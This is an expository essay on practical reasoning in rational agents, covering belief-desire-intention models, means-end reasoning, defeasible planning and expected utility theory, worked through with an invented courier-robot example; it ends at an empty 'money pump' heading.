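# Practical Reasoning in Rational Agents: From Beliefs and Goals to Action

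## What practical reasoning is and what it works with

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. It starts from what an agent believes and wants, and ends in an intention or an action. An agent here is anything that acts on information to get something, such as a person planning a trip or a delivery robot choosing its next stop. Theoretical reasoning also starts from beliefs, but ends in another belief, like the belief that the last train leaves at eleven.

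Philosophers, decision theorists and AI researchers all study practical reasoning, but for a long time each group worked on its own part of it. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes how AI researchers wrote programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, while decision theorists asked how to choose from a given list of options. The paper's design for an artificial agent does both. It is one of a family called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, named for the three things they represent explicitly.

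### Where the reasoning ends

Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, think it is arguably better to distinguish theoretical from practical reasoning by the attitudes they change than by their subject matter. Theoretical reasoning changes beliefs, and practical reasoning changes intentions. This holds even when practical reasoning leads straight to action, because the result is an intentional action rather than a mere bodily movement. Assigning facts to theoretical reasoning and values to practical reasoning works less well, because someone who weighs evidence also faces the normative question of what she ought to believe.

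Beliefs and intentions relate to the world in opposite ways, a difference philosophers call "direction of fit". Suppose a man intends to go shopping on Wednesday, and on Tuesday he notices that he has not yet gone. If he had believed the shopping was done, he should now give up that belief. But he can keep his intention, and on Wednesday he should make the world match it by going to the shops. Wallace and Kiesewetter compare intentions to an architect's blueprints and beliefs to sketches of an existing building.

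Philosophers disagree about where practical reasoning ends. On the narrowest view, all reasoning produces beliefs, and practical reasoning produces a belief about what one ought to do. The agent must still form an intention, but doing so is not part of the reasoning. On a broader view, the reasoning ends in the intention, and on a still broader view, which many trace to Aristotle, it ends in the action. Anyone who defines practical reasoning as ending in an intention or an action therefore rejects the narrowest view.

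Weakness of will shows why this disagreement matters. Suppose a woman judges that she should get back to her conference paper, but reads her mystery novel for another hour. On the narrow view, her reasoning was complete and something else failed, while on the broader views her reasoning stopped short. As Wallace and Kiesewetter point out, all sides can accept that practical reason includes some capacity to adjust intentions. The dispute is only about whether using that capacity counts as reasoning. This agreement is probably enough for anyone building an agent, because a robot that concludes it should recharge and then drives off without recharging needs fixing whether or not the faulty step counts as reasoning.

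### Beliefs, desires, goals, intentions and plans

A belief is the agent's picture of how things are. Engineers can use the word without its psychological sense. Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, allow a belief to be the value of a variable, a database entry or a formula in logic. An agent has to store beliefs because the world changes and the agent sees only part of it at any one time.

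A desire is a state of affairs the agent wants. Desires can conflict with each other and with what the agent believes possible. A student can want to spend the whole summer in Lisbon and also want to spend it in Oslo without being irrational.

A goal, which philosophers usually call an "end", is a desire the agent has chosen to pursue. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another and the agent to believe that it can achieve them. So the student can make Lisbon or Oslo her goal, but not both. To explain why a machine should store its goals, Georgeff and colleagues point to ordinary software, which runs each subroutine with no record of its purpose. If something fails, the program can recover only if a programmer foresaw that failure and wrote the recovery in. A traveller who misses her train can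 recover without such instructions because she remembers where she was trying to go.

An intention is a goal or an action that the agent is committed to, and it guides the agent's later reasoning. In Rao and Georgeff's model, an agent can intend a course of action only if it is already one of the agent's goals; the intention adds the commitment to attempt it. Intentions differ more sharply from desires. *Practical Reasoning Agents*, the lecture slides for Michael Wooldridge's textbook on multi-agent systems, quote the philosopher Michael Bratman on a man who would like to play basketball this afternoon. His desire is "merely a potential influencer" of what he does and has to compete with his other desires. Once he intends to play, he has settled the matter, and he will normally just go when the afternoon comes.

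This is also why intentions should be consistent with each other in a way that desires need not be. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman again used basketball as his example. He could want both to play and to finish a paper today, knowing he could not do both, without being irrational. Intending both with that knowledge would be a mistake because, roughly, it should be possible to carry out all of one's intentions if one's beliefs are true.

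A plan is a set of intentions structured as means and ends, and it can have gaps. Bratman and colleagues describe someone who will lecture until noon, pick up a book at the bookshop on the way back, attend a meeting and later collect her child from school. Her plan leaves out a stretch of time, because she has not decided what to do between the meeting and the school run. It also leaves out some means, since she has decided to buy the book but not which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use. Neither gap is a defect, because details about the far future are often not worth working out when the world may change before they matter.

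The same authors distinguish a plan from a plan recipe, which is a procedure the agent knows but has not adopted. For example, someone can know how to bake bread without being committed to baking any. A recipe is a kind of belief that certain actions bring about certain effects under certain conditions.

### Why beliefs and desires were not enough

Some earlier philosophers did not treat intention as a state separate from desire and belief. In a 1963 paper, Donald Davidson explained acting with an intention as acting for a suitable desire and belief. In an example Bratman later used, a man raises his arm because he wants to signal for a cab and believes that raising his arm will do it. On Davidson's account, the man's intention is not a further state of mind. This account does not easily explain intentions about the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives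 the case of a reviewer who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. He already has the intention, but he has done nothing so far that a desire and a belief could explain. Davidson later accepted that his first account had left such cases out.

Some philosophers still tried to explain an intention about the future as a combination of a desire and a belief. Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argued against this, and he summarised the argument in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). He asks why agents form intentions for the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. An agent with unlimited computing power might not need them, since it could compare all the available actions at every moment and take the best. But people and machines have limits. Deliberation takes time, and the world may change meanwhile in ways that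 undermine its assumptions. An intention formed on Monday lets Monday's deliberation govern what the agent does on Friday. It also helps with coordination. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, so his wife can plan to meet him and he can arrange the rest of his weekend around the flight. For this to work, the intention has to resist reconsideration to some degree. An ordinary desire does not, because a stronger desire may outweigh it tomorrow.

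A smaller argument in the 1984 paper starts from cases where people have to choose one of several options that look equally attractive given everything they want and believe. Once they choose, they treat that option differently from the rest, even though their original desires and beliefs favoured none of them. "Intention" is a good name for what has changed.

In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu defends the view that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs rather than a distinct state of mind. He addresses the facts that Bratman had cited against this view, namely that intentions control conduct, tend to persist and feed into further reasoning. Tenenbaum, in the abstract of a colloquium talk in Stockholm, suggests that Bratman was mainly attacking a view about rationality rather than psychology. According to that view, an agent is rational so long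 as it picks, on each occasion, the action that best satisfies its desires. If Tenenbaum is right, limited agents would still need rules for handling their intentions, even if Sinhababu is right about what intentions are made of.

Martha Pollack, one of Bratman's co-authors, draws a related distinction in her part of the paper by Georgeff and colleagues. A designer can build an agent out of beliefs, desires and intentions and still reject what she calls Bratman's Claim, that rational agents mostly focus their reasoning on what they already intend and pass over options that conflict with it.

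### Deliberation and means-end reasoning

Deliberation is weighing options and settling on one. Means-end reasoning is working out how to achieve something the agent already intends or wants. *Practical Reasoning Agents* distinguishes the two by their outputs, with deliberation producing intentions and means-end reasoning producing plans.

Bratman's example of a journey home involves both means-end reasoning and deliberation. He intends to fly on Sunday evening, so he needs a way to get from the hotel to the airport. Through means-end reasoning, he identifies the afternoon limousine, a cab and the bus as options. He rules out the limousine because he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. He then deliberates between the cab and the bus, weighing speed and convenience against cost.

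So deliberation can be about means as well as ends. It is natural to picture an agent that first decides what to achieve and then works out how, and the simplest programs do run in that order, but the second stage usually throws up choices of its own. The dependence runs the other way too. A decision theorist who starts from a list reading "cab, bus" is relying on means-end reasoning that somebody has already done, as Bratman and colleagues observe of decision theory in general. (Usage varies here. Wallace and Kiesewetter call all reflection about what to do "deliberation", which covers both activities.)

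### Two ways of being irrational

In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a person who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, but does not intend to get on it now. She fails to be structurally rational. Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's attitudes, whatever their content, so we can see her failure without knowing whether she needs groceries or whether her belief about the bike is true.

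A man who intends to bet his life savings on a horse race may have attitudes that fit together: he wants to be rich, he is sure his horse will win, and he intends to place the bet. If he is irrational, it is because he has strong reasons against betting and has responded to them badly. That is a failure of substantive rationality, which means responding correctly to the reasons or evidence one has. To judge him irrational, one has to know something about the odds and about what he knows of them.

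Philosophers had a particular motive for distinguishing what rationality requires from what a person has reason to do. If Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible, and believes that a cleaver is the most violent way, then Jo is irrational in some sense if he does not intend to use a cleaver. But it would be strange to conclude that he has a strong reason to use one. Stephen Darwall, whose 1983 book contains the original version of this example, held that Jo's irrationality is a failure of coherence and implies nothing about what he has reason to do.

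The distinction remains in dispute. John Broome and some others use "rationality" only for the structural kind. In Broome's example, Lois is about to eat fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat it, but she doesn't know it is there, and nobody would call her irrational. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that it requires people to respond only to the reasons available to them, which seems enough to answer this case.

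Other philosophers try to explain the structural kind by the substantive kind. They propose that a clash of attitudes is irrational because it guarantees that at least one of the attitudes is one the agent should not have. Critics reply with a version of the groceries case in which the shopping trip is optional. The shopper's reasons then permit her to go and permit her to stay off the bike, and her evidence supports the belief that the trip requires the bike. Each of her attitudes looks permissible, but together they still clash. If the critics are right, checking each attitude against the agent's reasons can miss a fault in the combination.

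### A courier robot

In an invented example, a courier robot has 10 units of charge and two parcels to deliver. Parcel A takes 6 units to deliver and is worth 10, while parcel B takes 5 units and is worth 8. The robot can deliver either parcel, but delivering both would take 11 units, so it would have to recharge first. The charger may be occupied, in which case the wait would make the robot miss A's deadline but not B's.

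The robot's beliefs are whatever it has stored about its charge, the costs, the deadlines and the charger. It has a desire for each delivery, and those desires conflict at its present charge. It also has recipes for driving to each address and for docking at the charger. It has not yet adopted any of these recipes, so it has no plan and intends nothing.

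## Reasoning from a goal to the means

A doctor deliberating about a patient takes it as settled that she should heal him and asks only how. Aristotle uses this example in the *Nicomachean Ethics* to explain deliberation, and many planning programs still work in much the way he describes.

On Aristotle's account, people assume an end and look for something that would bring it about. If several things would, they look for the easiest and best of them. If only one would, they ask how to get that, and then how to get whatever it requires, until they arrive at something they can do themselves. Then they stop inquiring and act, starting with the step they found last. If they find that a necessary step is impossible, for example because they need money and cannot get it, they give up. Aristotle counts help from friends among the possible steps, since the agent still initiates the action.

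### The practical syllogism

In *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, Aristotle presents reasoning from a goal to the means as short arguments, which philosophers call practical syllogisms. For example, I need a covering, and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat. I ought to make what I need, so I make a coat. The conclusion is the action itself, which follows at once unless something prevents it. The premises are of two kinds, "of the good and of the possible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s De Motu Animalium*, this chapter formally introduces the practical syllogism.

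Some of Aristotle's examples do not look like means-end reasoning. In one, everything sweet ought to be tasted, this is sweet, and so one tastes it. Hitchcock, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, treats such examples as means-end reasoning by counting eating a piece of chocolate as a means of tasting something sweet, which stretches the word "means" a little. Candace Vogler instead distinguishes a means to an action from a part of it. In the salad example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, buying watercress is a means to making a salad, while chopping the nuts is part of making it. But the cook takes both steps because she is making a salad, and a plan has to include both.

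A more serious problem with the coat argument is that a blanket is also a covering, so needing a covering does not show that one needs a coat. Making a coat is a good response to being cold, but the premises do not prove that it is necessary.

### Necessary and sufficient means

Thomason (2011), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, discusses the same problem in an example that Anthony Kenny took from Aristotle in the 1960s. Slightly reworded, a doctor reasons as follows:

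1. I am to heal this man.
2. If his humours come into balance, he will recover.
3. If he warms up, his humours will come into balance.
4. If I rub him, he will warm up.
5. So I'll rub him.

Kenny pointed out that the doctor's reasoning is invalid in ordinary logic. It has the form "P; if Q then P; if R then Q; if S then R; therefore S". One could argue in the same way that it must have rained because the street is wet and rain makes streets wet. Each "if" gives a sufficient means of producing the next result but doesn't rule out other means.

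Georg Henrik von Wright avoided the invalidity by using necessary means instead. Zwart, Franssen and Kroes (2018), in *Practical Inference*, analyse his standard example, which again I reword only slightly here:

1. Anna wants to make the hut habitable.
2. Unless she heats the hut, it will not become habitable.
3. So Anna must heat the hut.

The first premise states an end. The second states a causal fact about huts, which would be true whatever Anna wanted. The conclusion states what von Wright called a practical necessity, something an agent must do to attain her end. He thought the inference was valid in its own right and did not reduce it to ordinary logic. Zwart and colleagues find this ad hoc and try to improve on it. Their basic idea is that if every path from the present situation to a habitable hut includes heating it, and Anna is obliged to reach that end, then she is obliged to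 heat the hut.

In its simplest form, their argument uses two symbols. □ means "it is necessary, given how nature works, that", and O means "it ought to be that":

- O(habitable)
- □(habitable → heated)
- therefore O(heated)

To make this valid, they add the principle □(A → B) → (OA → OB), by which, if A is obligatory, so is whatever A requires. They consider this version too crude because it describes a single state of the world and cannot express a cold hut becoming warm. Their full version uses a logic of actions. It also replaces "Anna wants" with "Anna imposes an obligation on herself", which suits an intention better than a desire and seems too strong for someone who merely likes the idea of a habitable hut.

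If heating is sufficient but not necessary, the middle line becomes □(heated → habitable), and the principle yields only that if the hut ought to be heated, it ought to be habitable. Nothing follows about whether Anna should heat it. She has learned that heating would work, so she can compare it with whatever else would work.

So a means supports "I must" only if it is necessary, and if it is merely sufficient, it supports "I could". Means are rarely necessary. As Thomason says of the doctor, there is surely more than one way to heat a patient. Most everyday planning therefore uses sufficient means, and he concludes that means-end reasoning is more like heuristic search or abduction (reasoning from an observation to a plausible explanation) than deduction. Even for the courier robot, recharging before delivering both parcels is strictly necessary only if nobody can swap its battery or take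 one of the parcels.

### Whether the goal is a premise

Both arguments above list the agent's end among the premises. Elizabeth Anscombe thought this was a mistake. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, explains Anscombe's view with her example of a farmer who wants a Jersey cow. The farmer's premise is that the Hereford market has good Jerseys, and the conclusion is going there. The farmer's desire for a cow gives the premise its use. If the farmer wanted to ruin the farm, the same premise might be a reason to stay away.

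A desire can be a premise, but then it is a fact the agent reasons from and does not set the end. In another of Anscombe's examples, a woman who wants to kill her parents goes to a psychiatrist because of that desire. Her end is to get rid of the trouble it causes her.

Anscombe still thought practical inferences could be valid. On Small's account, a practical inference is valid if the action would be good provided that the end is good and the premises are true. It is also sound if the end is in fact good and the premises true. Planning programs similarly store the facts separately from the goal, and mixing them up leads to a specific kind of error, discussed below.

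### Why a new premise can undo the conclusion

In deductive logic, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then he is mortal, whatever else one learns about him. Practical inferences are defeasible, which means that new information can undo them even when the original premises are still true. Suppose the doctor learns that her patient has a contagious rash, and that by rubbing him she would infect herself and the rest of the ward. She should probably not rub him, even though she is still supposed to heal him and rubbing would still warm him up.

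In *Planning Agents*, Pollock uses the example of feeding his cat. Normally he can do this by putting food in a bowl in front of the cat, but this will not work if the cat is chasing a mouse, comatose, or frightened by the dishwasher, and one could extend the list forever. Even when the plan works, it can have an unwelcome result. Feeding the cat makes it slightly heavier, which matters only if it is balancing on a board that is about to give way. As Hitchcock describes Pollock's theory, if a goal is worth achieving, one can presume that a plan for achieving it is worthwhile, but the plan's other results can defeat this presumption.

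Von Wright's inference is valid, but new information can still undermine the reason to act on its conclusion. Suppose Anna discovers that the only fuel on the island is her boat, which she needs to get home. It is still true that she must heat the hut if she is to make it habitable, but she should reconsider whether to make it habitable at all. If she gives up that end, the inference remains valid, but its "must" no longer applies to her.

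### Objections and counter-objections

Pollock built a program called OSCAR that reasons defeasibly, meaning that a reason supports its conclusion until the program finds a defeater. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the reason to the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. OSCAR also reaches defeaters by reasoning, so it can find defeaters for those too.

One of OSCAR's rules is a presumption that things stay as they are. If the courier robot saw that the charger was free, it has a reason to believe the charger is still free a time Δt later. The strength of this reason is 2ρ^Δt − 1, where ρ is a constant slightly below 1. If ρ is 0.999, the strength is about 0.81 after 100 time steps and falls to zero after about 693 steps, which is also the cut-off in Pollock's code.

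This presumption causes trouble when actions change things. In 1986, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described what became known as the Yale Shooting Problem. A gun is loaded and pointing at Jones, who is alive, and shortly afterwards someone pulls the trigger. If things stay as they are, the gun is still loaded at that moment, so Jones will die. But the same presumption also implies that Jones stays alive. The two arguments are equally strong, so they defeat each other and the program reaches neither conclusion. Pollock's solution is an undercutting defeater, which cancels the presumption against a change once something has happened to cause that change. Pulling the trigger of a loaded gun cancels the presumption that Jones stays alive. Nothing has happened to unload the gun, so the program can still presume that it is loaded.

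Argumentation schemes treat the same problem as a kind of debate. A scheme is a standard form of argument with a list of critical questions, and the argument stands unless someone raises one that its defender cannot answer. In the scheme Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon proposed for practical reasoning, the proponent argues, roughly, that an agent should do some action in the present circumstances because it will lead to new circumstances that achieve a goal and thereby promote some value. An opponent can ask whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action would have that effect, whether another action would work as well, or whether the action would damage another value. For example, if the proponent argues that the courier should recharge first, an opponent might object that another robot is using the charger. The proponent could reply that the other robot is about to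 leave.

### Actions as lists of facts

A program needs a description of what its actions do in order to search for a plan. Pollock reports that almost all AI planning systems of his time used some variant of STRIPS, a representation that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. STRIPS gives each action a list of preconditions, an "add-list" of facts that the action makes true, and a "delete-list" of facts that stop being true.

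Suppose the courier robot's battery holds 15 units when full, the only charger is at the depot, and the robot has already loaded both parcels there. It cannot return to the depot between deliveries.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | at depot; charger free | charge is 15 | old charge level |
| Deliver A | charge at least 6; time left for A | A delivered; charge 6 lower | at depot; old charge level |
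| Deliver B | charge at least 5 | B delivered; charge 5 lower | at depot; old charge level |
| Wait | at depot; charger occupied | charger free | charger occupied; time left for A |

The robot is at the depot with 10 units of charge, there is time left for A, and it believes the charger is free. Its goal is to deliver both parcels. A backward search starts from that goal:

1. Deliver B would achieve half of the goal, so the program tries it as the last step. Before that step, the robot must have delivered A and must have at least 5 units left.
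2. Deliver A would take care of the other parcel. It uses 6 units, so the robot must have at least 11 before it starts, as well as time left for A.
3. The robot has only 10 units. Recharge would give it 15, provided that it is at the depot and the charger is free.
4. The robot believes that both of these are already true, so the search ends.

Reading the steps in reverse shows that the robot should first recharge, then deliver A, and then deliver B. This plan leaves it with 4 units.

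Recharging between the deliveries fails whichever parcel goes first, because each delivery deletes "at depot", which Recharge needs and no action restores. The plan to recharge first depends on the charger being free. If the robot learns that the charger is occupied, it can wait, but then it runs out of time for A, so this one new fact rules out recharging first as a way to deliver both parcels.

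The table above departs slightly from STRIPS, which allows only literals (simple facts or their negations) in its lists because the program does not reason about what else follows from them. "Charge 6 lower" is not a literal, so a designer would have to write a separate version of each delivery for each charge level.

Pollock calls the representation a kludge because a human has to work out in advance what the actions do. The designer faces the qualification problem of listing enough preconditions to guarantee the effects, as with the cat that might be asleep, scared or busy. The designer also faces the ramification problem of deciding which effects to include. Striking a match uses up the match, displaces some air and very slightly illuminates Alpha Centauri. Which of these effects matter depends on what one is planning, so Pollock argues that the designer often has to solve the planning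 problem before describing it to the planner. This seems right for an agent that might face almost anything, but it is much less of a problem for a courier robot with four actions.

### Planning by reasoning

Pollock instead makes planning part of the agent's ordinary defeasible reasoning. OSCAR still works backwards from goals, but it can stop to look for information when it needs to. If it has two goals, it plans for each separately and assumes, defeasibly, that it can combine the plans. Then it checks whether one plan might "clobber" the other, meaning that a step of one plan undoes something the other needs.

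The courier robot's separate plans for A and B have one step each, because ten units are enough for either delivery. The combined plan fails because delivering A leaves 4 units and B needs 5. OSCAR's first remedy for clobbering is to change the order, but delivering B first leaves 5 units, and A needs 6. The robot therefore has to plan again, this time including recharging.

Pollock argues that an agent should assume its plans fit together before checking, because in a realistic environment it could never finish checking and so would never get started. People also acquire new goals all the time, and they cannot rethink all their existing plans each time. He therefore gives the search for conflicts a low but still significant priority. This is risky for an agent whose early steps are irreversible. The courier, for example, cannot return to the depot, so it should do the sum before it leaves.

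The evidence that OSCAR's method works is fairly modest. In Pollock's worked example, Horatio is in a library and wants to know both Beethoven's birthday and the time. OSCAR works out that he should ask the librarian before going to the clock, because the clock is outside the library. Pollock estimates that OSCAR is about ten times slower than a comparable planner that uses a search algorithm, although the gap does not widen on harder problems. He describes OSCAR's planner as a proof of concept. It does not handle probabilities, and it cannot make conditional plans, such as taking another route if the traffic is heavy.

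### Where goals come from

So far the goal has been fixed. Aristotle thought deliberation worked this way, and standard planning programs also receive their goals from outside. Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, describes a case where this is unrealistic. He has been looking forward to a vacation and has a list of places he wants to visit. When he works out the details, he finds that the trip would cost too much and involve too much travelling, so he decides to visit fewer places. He could not have known which goals to drop before he started planning.

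Thomason calls the initial desires "wishes" and the ones that survive as goals "wants". He represents both beliefs and desires as defaults, which are rules of the form "if A, then conclude C unless something conflicts with it". Conflicting defaults may lead to several reasonable sets of conclusions, which he calls extensions.

Beliefs have to take priority over desires in this logic. Suppose a hiker believes that it will rain and that he will get wet if it does, but he would like to stay dry. If his desire could override his beliefs, he would conclude that he will stay dry, which is wishful thinking. Giving beliefs priority prevents this, but it doesn't help when no belief conflicts with the desire. Suppose someone would like a decaf and believes that he can have one only if the café has some. The logic lets him conclude that he will have a decaf, and therefore that the café has some. He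 is using what he wants as evidence about the world, an error that Anscombe's separation of ends from premises would prevent.

To fix this, Thomason adds actions to the logic. A candidate plan is now a series of steps together with a set of beliefs and satisfied desires. He accepts it only if everything in that set follows from the agent's beliefs and the steps alone. Wanting a decaf can give the agent a goal, but it cannot help show that the agent will get one.

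The logic often leaves more than one plan. In one example, an agent wants both block *a* and block *b* directly on top of block *c*, which has room for only one. The logic gives one plan for each desire but does not determine which to follow. Thomason thinks the agent should use numerical utilities to choose. He warns against using utilities to settle conflicts between beliefs, since the more attractive plan might rest on a false assumption. If the courier has one reason to think that the charger is free and another to think that it is occupied, the courier should not believe the charger is free just because that would be convenient.

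Thomason acknowledges that he has no independent semantics to test the logic against, and he judges it mostly by whether it gives sensible results in examples. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but it means a new example could easily reveal another problem, as the decaf example did.

Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, divide the route from desires to intentions into three stages. Desires and perceived opportunities produce provisional goals, planning searches for ways to achieve them, and evaluation determines which plans should become intentions. A goal can fail at either of the later stages, but the failure can be useful. In their example, a traveller realises that he has forgotten his toothpaste but does not know where to buy more. His plan fails, but he learns from it what he is missing, so when he later walks past a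 drugstore he recognises the opportunity and goes in.

They also suggest that a robot should always have some desire to recharge when its battery is not full, with a priority that rises as the charge falls. If it had the goal of recharging only when its battery was below 50%, it would miss the chance to recharge at 90% when it was near a charger and had nothing else to do. Their method cannot handle every conflict, though. A dieter who wants cheesecake might sensibly choose a low-calorie dessert instead. Their logic can select the diet or the cheesecake but not this compromise, because the dieter had no desire for the low-calorie dessert to begin with.

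The courier's two desires conflict in a similar way if the charger is occupied. The courier discovers by planning that it cannot deliver both parcels, so it has to give up one delivery as a goal. Planning alone does not determine which one, because that depends on what each delivery is worth.

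## Choosing between options by expected utility

The courier robot can deliver both parcels if the charger is free, but only one if the charger is occupied. Suppose the robot cannot see the charger from where it is loading, and the charging lane is one-way, so it cannot leave the queue without charging. The robot has to choose between leaving with parcel A at once and recharging first.

### The formula

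Expected utility theory ranks such options by a weighted average. With slightly different letters, the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is:

EU(a) = Σ P_a(o) · U(o)

Here *a* is an act, and the sum runs over its possible outcomes *o*. P_a(o) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*, a number that represents how much the agent prefers it.

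Beliefs enter the formula as probabilities, so the courier does not have to settle whether the charger is free. It only needs a degree of confidence, p, that it is. Desires and goals enter as utilities. The formula does not mark off goals from other desires, because every outcome has some utility and the agent trades them off. For the courier, the sums are:

| Act | Charger free (probability p) | Charger occupied (1 − p) | Expected utility |
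|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver A at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deliver B at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Recharge first | 18 | 8 | 18p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 10p |

Delivering B at once is worse than delivering A at once whatever p is. Recharging first is better than delivering A at once when 8 + 10p > 10, or p > 0.2. So if p is 0.3, the courier should recharge first even though the charger is probably occupied. A planner that stored only the charger's more likely state would treat the charger as occupied and not try to deliver the second parcel.

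The turning point for p depends on what the parcels are worth. If A were worth 16 instead of 10, recharging first would be worth 8 + 16p, and p would have to be above 0.5 for that to be the better option. The more A is worth, the more confident the courier must be about the charger before it chooses to recharge first.

If p is 0.5, recharging first has an expected utility of 13, so a courier that delivers A immediately gives up 3 units, judged by its own beliefs and values. Researchers measure this kind of loss, called the belief-action gap, when they test language models.

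P_a(o) is easy to interpret in the courier's case because the courier's choice has no bearing on whether the charger is free. In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence about the state of the world. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of the outcome given the act, so if we count dollars as utility, they value taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. Causal decision theorists point out that the $1 million is already in the box or not, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way. The two schools give the same advice whenever the acts are probabilistically independent of the states, as they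 are for the courier.

### What the utilities measure

Utility is different from money. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a poor man could not. Since the prizes are the same, they must be worth different amounts to the two men.

The choice between options can depend on the distances between the utilities as well as their order. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6 and a walker assigns 10 to being dry without an umbrella, 5 to being dry with one, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so taking it is better. If she changes the numbers to 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes stay in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is better.

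One can measure those distances with lotteries, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on the scale, you adjust the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until you are indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If the chance of Cardiff is then 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam's is 0 and Cardiff's is 1, or 4 if theirs are 1 and 5.

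The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. If the courier's designer doubled all of its utilities and added 5, the courier would still switch options at p = 0.2. Squaring the original utilities would keep their order but move the switching point to about 0.14.

### The constraints behind the formula

One argument for ranking options by a weighted average is that it gives good results in the long run, but this is not much help to someone who faces a choice only once. Another argument starts from constraints on preferences that seem reasonable in themselves. We write X ⪯ Y to mean that the agent finds Y at least as good as X.

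- Completeness: for any options X and Y, either X ⪯ Y or Y ⪯ X.
- Transitivity: if X ⪯ Y and Y ⪯ Z, then X ⪯ Z.
- Independence: for any option Z and any probability q above zero, X ⪯ Y exactly when (X with probability q, otherwise Z) ⪯ (Y with probability q, otherwise Z).
- Probabilistic coherence: no probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their probabilities.

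Completeness is easy to doubt. Someone might have no view about whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty, and many philosophers think that rationality does not require her to form one. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other constraints. For economists who take preferences to be nothing more than patterns of choice, completeness follows from the fact that a person who has to choose will choose something.

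Transitivity also has critics. Suppose you notice speed most when comparing cars X and Y, safety when comparing Y and Z, and beauty when comparing X and Z. You might then prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. John Broome would reply that the value of a fully described car should not depend on which car you compare it with. If the comparison changes what you would get, the description of the option should include that change.

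Independence requires an agent to ignore whatever two gambles have in common. The economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people do not. Offered $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, they take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, they take the chance of $5 million. Replacing an 89% chance of $1 million with an 89% chance of nothing in both options turns the first pair into the second, so independence rules out this pattern whatever utilities the agent assigns. There is still dispute over whether the pattern is a mistake or a reasonable dislike of risk. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility theory, lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to the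 theory, along with infinite value, goods that cannot be compared, and imprecise probabilities.

The courier's beliefs must be probabilistically coherent. Suppose it were 60% confident that the charger is free and 60% confident that it is occupied. It would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the charger is free, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if the charger is occupied. It would then pay $1.20 for both tickets, which together are certain to return exactly $1.

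### What a representation theorem proves

Representation theorems connect these constraints to the formula. The simplest covers a finite set of options without gambles. It shows that one can assign numbers to the options so that the agent always prefers the higher number if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. For gambles with known probabilities, von Neumann and Morgenstern added independence and a technical condition called continuity. They proved that an agent whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks gambles as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Leonard Savage later extended the result to cases without given probabilities, deriving both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences among acts.

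These theorems do not prove that anyone ought to satisfy the constraints. Someone can accept the proofs and still reject independence because of Allais's choices.

They also do not specify how the agent reaches its choices. Another encyclopedia's entry, also called *Decision Theory*, stresses that rational agents need only act as if they maximised expected utility. The formula is a standard for judging choices, and agents do not have to calculate it.

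The numbers in the theorem may not be the agent's real degrees of belief. We could instead describe the courier with "belief numbers" that are the squares of its probabilities. When p is 0.2, these are 0.04 for "free" and 0.64 for "occupied", which do not add up to 1. If we also say that the courier takes the square root of each number before multiplying by the utilities, we predict exactly the same choices. Preferring the standard description because it is simpler relies on a reason from outside the theorem. If a robot's designer stored p in its memory, we can check there, but people's choices alone do not settle whether the numbers are their real degrees of belief.

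Satisfying the constraints also doesn't make an agent's choices good. A courier that placed a high utility on ramming pedestrians could satisfy them all. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that Darwall made the same point about maximising utility as about Jo and the cleaver. He said that coherence requires an agent to maximise utility, but that this requirement gives nobody a reason to act.

### A money pump

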